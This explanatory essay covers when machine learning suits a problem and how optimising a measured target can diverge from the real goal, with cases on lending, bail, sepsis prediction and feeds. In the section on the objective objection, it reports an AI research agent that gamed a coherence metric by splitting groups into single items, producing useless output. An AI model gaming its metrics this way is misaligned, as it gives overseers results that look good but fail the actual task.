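# Whether machine learning should be applied everywhere, and what happens when it optimises the wrong objective

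## What machine learning optimises, and the two objections to using it everywhere

Machine learning makes a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Banks use it to decide on loans, hospitals to flag patients at risk, shops to choose which goods to show, and social media companies to rank posts. Critics of its spread raise two objections. The first is that people apply it to problems it does not suit. The second is that a system built with it drives up some number that is easy to record, such as sales or clicks, when the people it serves wanted something else. Both objections can apply to the same product, but they rest on different premises and call for different remedies.

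### How a model learns from examples

Both objections mostly concern supervised learning, in which the examples come with the right answers attached. *Supervised Learning*, part of Google's beginner course, explains it with rainfall. Each example is like a row in a spreadsheet. Most of the columns hold inputs, or features, such as temperature, humidity, cloud cover and air pressure. One column holds the target, or label, which is the amount of rain that fell. Training begins with a formula that has adjustable numbers. If the formula predicts 1.15 inches for a day on which 0.75 inches fell, the training procedure computes the loss, a measure of the gap between the two, and adjusts the numbers to bring the prediction closer to 0.75. It does this for every row, sometimes several times, until it can't make the predictions any better on average. The result is a model, a function that turns an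 input into a prediction, including for days not yet recorded.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) states the same thing formally. When the target can take only two values, a model's error rate is the share of cases in which its prediction differs from the target, and the aim is to find the model with the lowest error rate. The book's example is guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The rule is to pick whichever sex is more common among snails with that number of rings, which means male up to eight rings and female from nine. No other rule that uses only the ring count makes fewer mistakes, but this one still makes many, because males and females are about equally common at most ring counts. Training can at best make full use of the information in the inputs.

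A model can achieve a low error on its training examples by storing the answers, so engineers also test it on examples it has not seen. This test assumes that the new cases come from the same process as the old ones. For example, a model trained on a hundred years of rainfall data, all from July, will give poor forecasts for January.

### From a prediction to an action

A forecast has an effect only when a person or another program acts on it, and the error measure used in training may not account for that action. Google's *Framing an ML problem* describes a company that wants to keep popular videos in fast storage. Its software stores a video there only if the model predicts at least 30 views. If a video will actually get 30 views, predictions of 28 and 32 are equally wrong by the model's error measure, but the software stores the video only if the prediction is 32.

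Shops and social media usually use a model's scores to rank items. They have more items than fit on a screen, so the model scores each one for the person looking, and the software shows the highest-scoring ones in order. Selection works in much the same way, but with a cut-off. For example, a lender approves the applicants above some score, and an employer interviews the highest twenty. A small difference in score can decide who or what gets chosen. The choice also affects later data, because nobody can click on a post that the software never showed them.

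Liu, Raji and colleagues argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that adopting a predictive model is a policy change, and should be judged by its outcomes rather than the model's accuracy. One of their examples is a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a tool recommending job programmes for unemployed people. The caseworkers largely ignored it, and even good recommendations could do little for people whose caseworkers did not follow them.

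### Goal, target, objective and proxy

Four terms need to be distinguished, and one example can illustrate them all. An online shop has room for one item at the top of its page, and a model chooses which item to show.

The *goal* is what the people concerned want the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. In this example, the goal is for shoppers to end up with things they are glad to own. The *target* is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, here whether a person who saw an item bought it. The *objective* is the quantity that the whole system is built to maximise or minimise, such as sales per viewer. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Sales are a reasonable proxy for shoppers' satisfaction, since people mostly buy what they expect to like.

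Now suppose the shop stocks two items.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers who buy | 10% | 7% |
| Buyers who regret it | 40% | 5% |
| Sales per viewer | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| Purchases not regretted, per viewer | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.060 | 0.07 × 0.95 = 0.0665 |

A ranks first by sales, but B ranks first by purchases that nobody regrets. For every thousand viewers, A brings in thirty more sales than B and about thirty-six more regretted purchases.

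The model's estimates of 10% and 7% are exactly right, so more data would only make the shop more confident in ranking A first. To put B first, someone has to change what the system ranks by. That requires some record of regret, from returns or a survey, which the shop may not have. Returns would be a proxy too, since they miss customers who regret a purchase but don't think it's worth sending back. Whether the ranking is wrong also depends on whose goal counts. If the owner cares only about the number of sales, the ranking is correct for the owner's goal.

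The target and the objective can also differ. In Google's course, a hypothetical video app has the goal of recommending useful videos. The target its model predicts is whether a user will click, and the app's objective is for users to spend 20 percent more time on the site. The course points out that such a model might predict clicks well but start recommending clickbait, which would work against the objective because users would then engage less.

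A model usually can't be trained on the goal directly, because the data doesn't record it. No dataset records whether a video was useful to the person who watched it, and Google finds a problem with each proxy: most users never press "like", people sometimes share videos because they dislike them, and watch time favours long videos over short ones. It advises picking the proxy with the fewest problems. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer who wants to hire personable sales staff but cannot say how to measure "personable", and so settles for predicted sales figures. For lending, *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of predicting "creditworthiness" by predicting the probability of a missed payment.

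### The suitability objection

The first complaint, set out as an argument, has three premises.

1. Some problems lack what learning needs.
2. People use machine learning on those problems anyway.
3. When they do, it does harm, or it wastes effort.

If all three premises hold, machine learning should not be applied everywhere. The argument only has to be true of *some* problems, and even the companies that sell the technology hardly dispute the first premise. Google's *Understand the problem* warns beginners against treating machine learning as a universal tool. It calls for plentiful, reliable, correct and representative data, inputs that are relevant to the target, and an action that the prediction can guide. It also tells engineers to first build a simple method that doesn't use machine learning, as a benchmark for the model to beat.

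A stronger version of the first premise is that no model can do certain tasks, whatever the data. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, call these impossible tasks. Their best-known example is inferring "criminality" from a person's face, when there is no plausible connection between the two. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems that will never do what their makers claim. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) extends the category to general-purpose AI, or systems built for many kinds of task. Raji and colleagues concede that some arguments for impossibility are hard to use in practice because they rest on disputed philosophical or moral claims.

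For the second premise, Raji and colleagues worked from a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. One failure they describe is a facial recognition pilot at New York's transit authority, which continued the programme despite a reported error rate of 100%. The collection shows that such failures happen but not how often, because nobody logged the systems that worked. It also covers anything that claimed to be AI or "data-driven", quite possibly including systems with hand-written rules, so it is weaker evidence about machine learning than it first appears.

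The harm in the third premise can be severe. Raji and colleagues report that Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud falsely flagged over 20,000 cases, and one person it flagged had to file for bankruptcy. Waste is less dramatic and probably more common. Passi and Barocas watched a data science team try to identify good sales leads for car dealers among people with poor credit. The dealers shared little data about whom they approved for loans, so the team tried to predict whether a person's credit score was above 500. In the range that mattered, its models did at best slightly better than a coin toss, and the company halted the project.

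### The objective objection

The second complaint also has three premises, and none of them says that the model predicts badly.

1. A learning system drives up the quantity that its builders measure.
2. What people want is often something other than that quantity.
3. Strong pressure on the measured quantity pushes out what people want.

The first premise is close to a description of the method. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) calls optimising a metric central to most current AI. Textbooks define machine learning as systems that improve through experience, and the applied mathematician Chris Wiggins notes in a column for Columbia University's Data Science Institute that on a platform such as Facebook "a technologist has chosen how to quantify" the improvement. Newer systems that run whole experiments by themselves also optimise a chosen metric.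 *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI research agent that sorted items into a hierarchy of groups and was scored on how coherent the groups were. The agent raised the score by making the groups ever finer, until the deep levels held single items and the result was useless. The engineers added a constraint and a further measure, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three of their criteria for a usable result at once. They took this as a sign that the criteria conflicted.

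The case for the second premise is that the data lack a column for what developers want to know. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) tabulates eight systems that make decisions about people and lists, for each, what its developers wanted to know and what the model predicts instead. For instance, a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is meant to help find child maltreatment, but it predicts placement in foster care, or repeated referrals to the authorities within two years.

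Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. An imperfect proxy can be harmless so long as it rises and falls with the goal. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers on Google's site, says in the chapter *Your First Objective* that early in a project all the numbers one cares about tend to rise together, even those nobody is directly optimising, so there is little point in agonising over which to choose. The objection therefore depends on the claim that the gap between measure and goal widens as the measure is optimised. This is roughly what people mean by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once someone makes it a target.

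### Why the objections are independent

A problem can suit machine learning and still have the wrong objective, as in the two-item shop, where purchases are plentiful, easy to record and, by stipulation, perfectly predicted. A problem can also have the right objective but too little useful data. Google's course gives the example of a call centre that wants to tell callers how long they will be on hold. Time on hold is exactly what the callers want to know, but the data seem to contain too little to predict it, so the course recommends starting with a simple rule of thumb. The car-finance project arguably had both problems, since a credit score above 500 stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for the quality of a lead, and the team could not predict even the score. Rain forecasting, with good records from all seasons, has neither problem.

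The two objections conflict, though, when applied to the same system. Raji and colleagues remark that anyone who fears a system will work too well must assume that it works. If a model's predictions are no better than chance, ranking by them hardly optimises the measured quantity, so the third premise of the objective objection does not apply. A critic who says that a feed's predictions are worthless and that the feed has users hooked therefore needs to explain how both can be true.

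The remedy for the suitability objection is to remove the model or never build it, whereas the objective objection can be met by keeping the model and changing what it optimises. According to the Partnership on AI, platform companies have already tried changing the objective. YouTube began using measures of user satisfaction in its recommendations around 2015, and Facebook added measures of well-being to its News Feed in 2017.

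Social media ranking is a good place to test both objections, partly because data are plentiful. The usual objective is *engagement*, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) adds return visits to the list and states the objection about objectives in its strongest form, which is that if outrage raises attention, the system will learn to supply outrage. Researchers can test whether outrage does raise attention, and by how much. A feed can also run without learned ranking, showing posts from the accounts a person follows with the newest first, which provides the kind of benchmark that Google's course recommends.

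Comparing a chronological feed with one that ranks by engagement does not cleanly test the suitability objection. Switching off the ranking removes both machine learning and the engagement objective, so a better result could be due to removing either. Separating the two effects requires a third feed that uses machine learning to rank for something other than engagement.

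## Which problems suit machine learning and which do not

Engineers largely agree on how to judge whether a problem suits machine learning. They ask whether simpler software could do the job, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether suitable data exist. Critics mostly accept these tests but argue that one widespread use, predicting what will happen to individual people, fails them.

### The tests engineers use

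The textbook chapter *When to use Machine Learning* recommends hand-written code wherever it is good enough, because a learned model adds cost and sometimes gets things wrong. It lists three classes of problem, taken from the engineer Geoff Hulten, for which a model may be worthwhile. The first is intrinsically hard problems. For example, people recognise spoken words easily but cannot write down rules for a program to do the same. The second is big problems, for which people could write the rules, but there would be too many rules and exceptions to maintain. This is why search engines replaced hand-edited directories of websites. The third is problems that change over time, such as musical taste, where the rules would need constant rewriting.

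A problem suits machine learning only if the application can tolerate mistakes or its builders have a way to catch them. For example, a physician can confirm a model's cancer finding with a biopsy before anyone operates. There must also be data, and if the problem changes over time, new data must keep coming in. Finally, the benefits must outweigh the costs, which include running the model and paying people to monitor it.

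The benefits of machine learning should be compared with those of a simpler method. Zinkevich's first rule for engineers is not to be afraid of launching a product without machine learning. A new product has no data yet, and a model adapted from another problem will probably do worse than a basic rule of thumb. Predictive Analytics World reprints his rough estimate that if machine learning would bring a 100% boost, a rule of thumb would bring half of it. This is an experienced engineer's guess, not a measurement, but it implies that the other half of the gain must justify the model's whole cost.

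Three applications show how the tests come out.

| | Adding up accounts | Speech recognition | Music recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people write the rules? | Yes, exactly | No | Only in part, and they keep changing |
| Are mistakes tolerable? | No | Depends on the use | Mostly |
| Are there data to learn from? | Not needed | Recordings with transcripts | What listeners play and skip |
| How good is a simple method? | Perfect | Poor | Fair |

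Adding up accounts does not suit machine learning. The correct total follows from known rules, so a model could only match ordinary code or do worse. This does not rule out machine learning for other accounting tasks, such as reading a crumpled receipt, for which there are no known rules.

Whether speech recognition suits a task depends on what happens after a mistake. Someone dictating a message can see a wrong word and fix it. Mistakes were harder to correct in a British case described by Raji and colleagues. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for students who had paid others to sit their English exams. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Experts' later estimates of the method's error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. About 12,500 people appealed their immigration decisions and 3,600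 won, though only a fraction of those won by disproving the cheating charge.

Music recommendation suits machine learning, but less clearly than one might expect, because simpler methods are available. A streaming service could suggest the most popular songs by artists the listener already plays, or have experts put together twenty playlists and offer the closest match. A model has to beat these methods by enough to justify its cost. A single bad recommendation does little harm, but a model that systematically passes over some group of artists does them real harm.

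Ranking a social media feed looks much like recommending music. There are too many posts for hand-written rules, tastes change, data are plentiful, and one badly chosen post wastes only a second or two of the reader's time. A critic of feeds who accepts these tests therefore has to argue mainly that feeds optimise the wrong objective, or that they cause harms that build up over many posts.

### Perception, judgement and social outcomes

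In a 2019 talk, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, grouped uses of AI by the kind of answer they need. His groups are perception, automated judgement and the prediction of social outcomes.

Perception problems include turning speech into text, matching faces and finding tumours on scans. The right answer already exists, and the recording or image usually contains enough information to find it. Progress had been fastest on these problems. Still, a system that does well in tests may do badly in use. Raji and colleagues cite records showing that police in Las Vegas ran almost half of one year's facial recognition searches on unsuitable images.

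Automated judgement includes filtering spam, grading essays, spotting hate speech and recommending content. The right answer in these tasks is whatever a sensible person would decide, so people can disagree about it, and it changes as language and customs change. A model trained on past decisions avoids people's inconsistency but copies their other faults. Wang and colleagues point out that if doctors overlooked an early sign of disease in a set of medical images, the images are labelled "healthy", and a model trained on them will overlook the sign too.

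Some machine learning systems try to predict social outcomes, such as who will commit another crime, do well in a job or neglect a child. Narayanan called this group of applications "fundamentally dubious". The outcome has not happened yet when the model makes its prediction, and it may depend on events that no record could contain.

Hiring software shows how a machine learning product can sell without working. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its tool predicts job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, a program that assesses applicants from video, found that it scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Narayanan suspects that employers don't much care, because ordinary interviews predict performance badly too and the software is cheaper.

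The grouping is a rule of thumb, and some problems fit more than one group. A recommender system imitates judgement by predicting a future event, whether a person will click. Unlike crimes, clicks happen within seconds and in enormous numbers, so the model can be corrected constantly. Klotz, in *The Perils of Applying AI Prediction to Complex Decisions*, interviewed the Stanford economist Susan Athey, who makes a similar distinction. A board game has a vast number of possible positions but is easy in one respect, because the computer can play it over and over and every game has a clear result. A business decision whose result appears six months later might take years to learn from.

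### How systems fail

Raji and colleagues sorted their collection of reported failures into four groups, which matter because the remedies differ.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No system could do what its makers claim | Forecasting crime without accurate records of it |
| Engineering failures | Developers design, build or test the system badly | A benefits formula based on corrupt data |
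| Failures after deployment | Conditions or users differ from what developers expected | Police searching with unsuitable photographs |
| Communication failures | Sellers misstate what the product does | "AI" bookkeeping done mostly by hand |

The first group includes both conceptually impossible tasks, such as judging criminality from a face, and practically impossible ones. Raji and colleagues count predictive policing, which forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them, as practically impossible. Crime is a clear enough concept, but victims report only some crimes, and police find more crime where they look harder, so the accurate records a model would need "will never exist".

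Whether a task is practically impossible can depend on who attempts it and when. IBM's attempts to support cancer treatment were hampered by American health records, which hospitals keep largely for billing and which are often incomplete. In one project, developers used made-up patients instead of real ones, and the system gave unsafe recommendations. A developer with better records might have managed the same task. A judgement that a task is impractical for this kind of reason should be dated because it may stop being true, unlike the judgement that criminality cannot be read from faces.

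Engineering failures can, in principle, be fixed. Idaho built a formula to set limits on Medicaid assistance, a form of public health coverage, for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The state had to throw out two-thirds of its records because of data entry errors and nonsensical entries, and used the rest. Other systems fail because they lack a safeguard. Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector in 2014 because people could silence it with a wave of the hand, and the sensor sometimes mistook other movements for a wave. No sensor detects waves perfectly, so the mistake was letting one gesture switch off an alarm.

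ScaleFactor, a bookkeeping company, raised money by claiming that its AI could replace accountants for small businesses. According to former employees, dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand. Some customers received books full of errors and had to hire accountants again.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic case against a whole class of uses in 2023. They coined the term *predictive optimisation* for using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. A college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades is doing this. A fixed cut-off on a test score would not count, because it involves no machine learning, nor would a model that imitated the college's admissions officers, because it predicts no future event.

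The researchers searched 387 news articles, papers, reports and descriptions of data science competitions for real cases and found 47 applications. They picked eight for close study, choosing widespread systems that are still in use and whose decisions seriously affect people's lives. The eight predict crime or failure to appear in court before trial (a tool called COMPAS), child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of school, creditworthiness, suicide, medical risk and life insurance risk. The researchers drew their objections from the existing literature. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a short account of the project, mentions more than 100 papers on the shortcomings of such systems, which the researchers condensed into seven flaws.

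| Flaw | Illustration |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student likely to leave college because of a move to another city gains little from extra tuition |
| The target differs from the goal | Re-arrest stands in for offending, and health costs for health needs |
| The training data do not match the place of use | In some areas using one pretrial tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people |
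| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs does about as well as COMPAS with 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that means the same risk in both cannot also wrongly flag both equally often |
| People cannot contest the decision | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People adapt to the score | Defendants can guess which questionnaire answers look bad |

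Wang and colleagues checked eight systems for seven flaws and found concrete or partial evidence for all 56 combinations. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show why theirs is an exception. The project supplies 27 questions for them to answer. Fixing the flaws one at a time tends to remove what made the product attractive. For example, a proper appeals process needs staff, and saving on staff was a main reason to buy the software.

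A full grid is weaker evidence against these systems than it appears. More than half of the entries rest on partial evidence, meaning research on a similar system or the researchers' own reasoning, and for the life insurance tool all seven do. Wang and colleagues reply, fairly, that companies' secrecy is a large part of the reason. The more serious limitation is that the grid records whether a flaw is present but not how large it is. Judges, loan officers and caseworkers have most of these flaws too, so a system could have all seven and still be better than what it replaced.

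They partly allow for this. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, and they set a much lower standard for a system that decides who sees holiday adverts than for one that decides who stays in jail. They also suggest replacements, including simple formulas a person can work out by hand, lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and published categories. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, officials allocated them by categories such as age and occupation. A model might have ranked individuals by risk of death more precisely, but people could understand the categories, argue about them and see roughly when their turn would come.

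### How far people's futures can be predicted

The best-known test of machine learning's limits is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Salganik and colleagues published in 2020. Researchers had followed children and their families for fifteen years and recorded 12,942 variables about them. They gave much of this data to 160 teams and asked them to predict unseen outcomes, including school grades, evictions and layoffs. The most accurate entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables, and many did worse.

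This is the engineers' comparison with a simple baseline, and machine learning barely passed it. The four-variable model had some success, so some things about people's lives can be predicted, but the elaborate methods added very little. In a later study, also described by Liu and colleagues, Lundberg and others interviewed participants to find out why and concluded that circumstances not measured in the surveys had a large influence on how people's lives went. Researchers could in principle measure more of those circumstances, which might improve the predictions, but they can't measure chance events that haven't happened yet.

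Later findings are mostly similar. In Wisconsin, information about schools and districts worked as well as risk scores for individual pupils in targeting dropout prevention. The evidence from a study of police misconduct is less clear. Liu and colleagues call the study's one-variable rule competitive with modern machine learning, but its recall, the share of relevant cases it found, was 25 to 30 percent lower. A police department might well pay for a machine learning model to find those additional cases.

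The other famous case is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Understanding this case requires a measure called AUC, short for "area under the curve", which compares every patient who develops sepsis with every patient who does not. AUC is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the patient who develops sepsis, with ties counting as half. For example, if two patients who develop sepsis score 0.9 and 0.4, and three who don't score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs. The model gets five right and one wrong, since 0.4 is below 0.6, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

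Epic, one of the largest health software companies in the United States, released its sepsis tool in 2017 and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021 outside researchers measured an AUC of 0.63. At that level, if you pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, the tool scores the patient without sepsis as higher risk in 37 of every hundred pairs, compared with the 17 to 24 implied by Epic's figures.

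AUC only measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. A hospital also has to choose the score that triggers an alert. In the outside evaluation, the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. At those rates, a group of 1,000 patients, 70 of them with sepsis, would produce 180 alerts, of which about 23 would be correct, and 47 patients with sepsis would go unflagged. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore alerts, including correct ones.

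After the study and several news reports, Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. Other sepsis tools have done better since. Liu and colleagues cite one that led to more treatment and worked at a second location, and another whose introduction coincided with fewer deaths, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Wang and colleagues use the Epic case as evidence of limits to prediction, but it fits better among engineering failures, where Raji and colleagues put it. Sepsis is a bodily process with measurable signs, and the main problem seems to have been that Epic supplied one model to very different hospitals without enough testing.

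### Predicting an outcome and knowing what to do about it

A forecast is enough for some decisions, but even a perfect one may not help with others. In 2015 Kleinberg and colleagues gave the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, who only needs to know if it will rain, because the umbrella works whenever it rains and carrying it doesn't affect the weather. They argued that many policy problems have this form. Liu and colleagues contrasted this with a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug, who needs to know how the patient would fare with the drug and without it.

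Athey's example is a call centre choosing whom to ring. With made-up numbers for two customers, it looks like this.

| | Buys without a call | Buys after a call | Difference made by the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| Customer B | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

A model trained to predict who buys after a call ranks A first. Its predictions may be exactly right, but the company would gain far more by calling B. Athey also mentions a 2012 study in which eBay's economists found that certain adverts had seemed hugely effective but brought in no new customers, because the people who saw them were already on their way to the site.

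Y(0) is a person's outcome without some action, and Y(1) is their outcome with it. Ranking people by risk uses the expected value of Y(0), while ranking them by benefit uses the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, since a customer either gets the call or doesn't. Supervised learning therefore lacks the column of right answers it needs to learn an action's effect on an individual. To estimate that effect, researchers have to run an experiment or make assumptions about how people came to receive the action in the past.

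Ignoring past actions can reverse a prediction. Wang and colleagues describe a model of hospital readmission that scored patients with asthma as lower risk. These patients did return less often, but because hospitals tended to send them to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who could do without intensive care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept patients with asthma well.

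The distinction matters more when the people at highest risk are not the ones an action helps most. Under one American programme, states scored people claiming unemployment benefit by how long they were likely to stay on it, and required those with high scores to attend job services. Black and colleagues found in 2003 that the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In data from Cook County, Illinois, electronic monitoring before trial seemed to improve court attendance slightly more among people at higher risk of missing their date, so ranking by risk came close to ranking by benefit within each racial group. But the estimated effects were larger for white defendants than for Black and Hispanic defendants, so a single risk threshold for everyone would not direct monitoring to the people whose attendance it would improve most.

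Wang and colleagues go further and report finding no problem of the umbrella kind among those they examined. They criticise the main example of Kleinberg and colleagues, hip and knee replacements for patients who die within the year and so gain little from surgery. Giving the riskiest tenth of operations to healthier patients would avoid 10,512 futile ones but delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, which is nearly four wrong predictions for each right one. The ratio alone does not rule out the proposal, because every delayed operation goes to another patient who also needs it. The better objection is that the model predicts who will die, not who will gain most from surgery.

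Liu and colleagues take a more moderate position. They note that prediction is enough when an action helps everyone concerned, whatever their circumstances. Ranking people by risk is also right if a society chooses to help those in greatest need first, as it may do even when the help would do more for others. They ask only that officials make this choice openly. They also cite theoretical work and a study of unemployment in Germany that found that when help is very scarce, paying for more of it usually does more good than predicting better who should get it.

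One clear success in education is advising guided by student data, which raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University. The trial tested the data and the advice together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed. A study of Wisconsin's statewide system for flagging likely dropouts suggested that the system had little or no effect.

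### Human decisions as the alternative

Defenders of these systems reply that somebody has to decide who gets bail, and that the people who do so now are often bad at it. They have a point. Human judgement is inconsistent, slow, expensive and open to prejudice, as Wang and colleagues themselves say, and fixed rules are crude and seldom tested. On this view, a model only has to predict better than the judge, even if it does not predict well.

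The strongest evidence for the reply is a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Narayanan calls a landmark. It compared judges' decisions with what would have happened under a model that ranked defendants by risk. In one simulation, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The researchers reported that it could do this while also reducing racial disparities. If anything near those gains is achievable, refusing to use the model also harms people, including those whom judges now jail for no benefit to anyone.

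These results come from a simulation based on estimates of how people who were in jail would have behaved if released. They also depend on courts following the model, but real judges use their discretion. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, not because the score was more biased.

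The bail study leaves open how much crime must be prevented to justify a day in jail. To estimate this, Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents in a 2022 paper to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents rated even short stays as so harmful that the two researchers concluded no existing tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. This counts against jailing people on predictions at all, including those judges make without a tool. If anything, it is a reason to use the model's advantage over judges to release more people.

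Besides relying on judges or models, courts can send defendants reminders. Many people miss court dates because they forget or cannot get time off work, and one study found that simple reminders were enough to reduce missed appearances. Ranking defendants by their risk of not turning up would not reveal this option.

Models do not always outperform people either. Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. Evaluators have to measure, case by case, whether a model outperforms the people it would replace and what happens when people work with it. Ludwig and colleagues were more optimistic in 2024, arguing that public spending on such tools can more than pay for itself, partly because one jurisdiction can reuse what another has built. But Epic's experience, and the pretrial tool whose training data did not match some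 of the places that used it, suggest that a tool needs to be tested again each time it is reused.

### What general-purpose language models change

Most of the evidence so far concerns models trained for one task. A firm that wanted to sort customer complaints by topic used to need thousands of examples sorted by hand. Now the firm can describe the topics in plain words to a general-purpose language model, which has learned from a huge and varied body of text, and try the result the same day. Many tasks that failed the tests because data was scarce or a custom model cost too much now pass.

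Developers need less data than they used to, but *When to use Machine Learning* notes that they still need some examples to write good instructions and to check that the model follows them on realistic inputs. Checking has become harder in one way, because systems now have so many uses. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* observes that this makes it difficult to design representative tests, and so hard to say definitely what the systems can do. Old failures are a poor guide too. Raji and colleagues describe a language model in Google's search that, when someone asked what to do during a seizure, returned a list of things *not* to do, but that was in 2022 or earlier, several generations of models ago.

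Programming is probably the clearest example of a task that was once unsuited to machine learning and now suits it. A mistake in code is often tolerable because the programmer can run the program and see whether it works. This helps even in accounting. A language model is still the wrong tool for adding up a ledger, but it can write an ordinary program that does so, and an accountant can test that program against known totals.

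The change helps less with predictions about people. Liu and colleagues argue that their analysis applies to any kind of predictive model, including generative AI. Even with a better model, no one can observe both what happens to a person with help and what happens without it. A language model might predict more accurately because it can process caseworkers' notes and other text that the Fragile Families teams could not easily use, but it is unclear whether that information would raise accuracy much.

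### Where adoption pays

If organisations were mostly applying AI to suitable problems, their results would probably show it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one part of the business. Only 37% said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as a year earlier, even though the share using AI at scale had risen from 38% to 44%. About 6% attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and called its impact significant.

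Individuals were much more positive. Eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, and half said it helped them make better decisions. Some of that gap may exist because people overestimate how much AI improves their work. They may also be saving time without raising profit, since an hour saved on a report adds to profit only if the employee uses it for something valuable.

Respondents most often reported lower costs in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. About 41% reported savings in supply chains, though most of these savings were 10% or less. Higher revenue was most common in marketing and sales. These areas largely involve many repeated decisions with fairly quick results, which fits Athey's account of what makes a problem easy, but only loosely, because a department does many different tasks and respondents were not asked which of them AI had improved.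 Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, have had a more concrete effect. Almost a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with such tools.

Nobody audited these answers, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. The survey also groups chatbots with older predictive models, so it cannot show which kind is profitable. A missing effect on earnings doesn't prove that a project was unsuitable, because a new system may cost money for years before it brings any in, and about one in five respondents said that running costs were already limiting their use of AI. The small group with large gains had more often redesigned the work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. The redesign may have produced the gains, or the firms with the most to gain may have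 been the ones willing to redesign.

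## The gap between a measured target and the goal it stands for

As in the two-item shop, a model can predict its target perfectly and still fail, because the target is not the goal. For any one person, let G be what the decision-maker wants to know, T the recorded target and P the model's prediction, all on the same scale. Then

P − G = (P − T) + (T − G)

Training reduces P − T, the error in predicting the target. It does not reduce T − G, the gap between the target and the goal, because the data don't include G. Even if P equals T for everyone, T − G stays the same. Wang and colleagues call this gap a target-construct mismatch. Social scientists use "construct" to mean an idea, such as need or skill, that nobody can observe directly.

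### Faults that look similar

Suppose a hospital wants to find its sickest patients and trains a model on their medical bills. Several things could go wrong.

| Fault | Case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Target-goal mismatch | The bills are correct, but some very sick patients have small ones | Choose another target |
| Random measurement error | Clerks mistype some bills, too high as often as too low | Use more records |
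| Overfitting | The model memorises last year's patients and fails on this year's | Simplify the model and test it on new patients |
| Software bug | The program reads one clinic's dollars as cents | Correct the code |
| Unrepresentative data | A model trained on office workers scores retired miners | Collect data where the model will be used |
| Deliberate misuse | An insurer uses the scores to get rid of sick customers | Restrict who may use the scores |

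One way to recognise a mismatch is to imagine that the model predicts every correctly recorded bill exactly. Overfitting and unrepresentative data would no longer matter, but sick patients with small bills would still get low scores. An insurer could also still misuse the model, but in that case the insurer has a different goal from the hospital.

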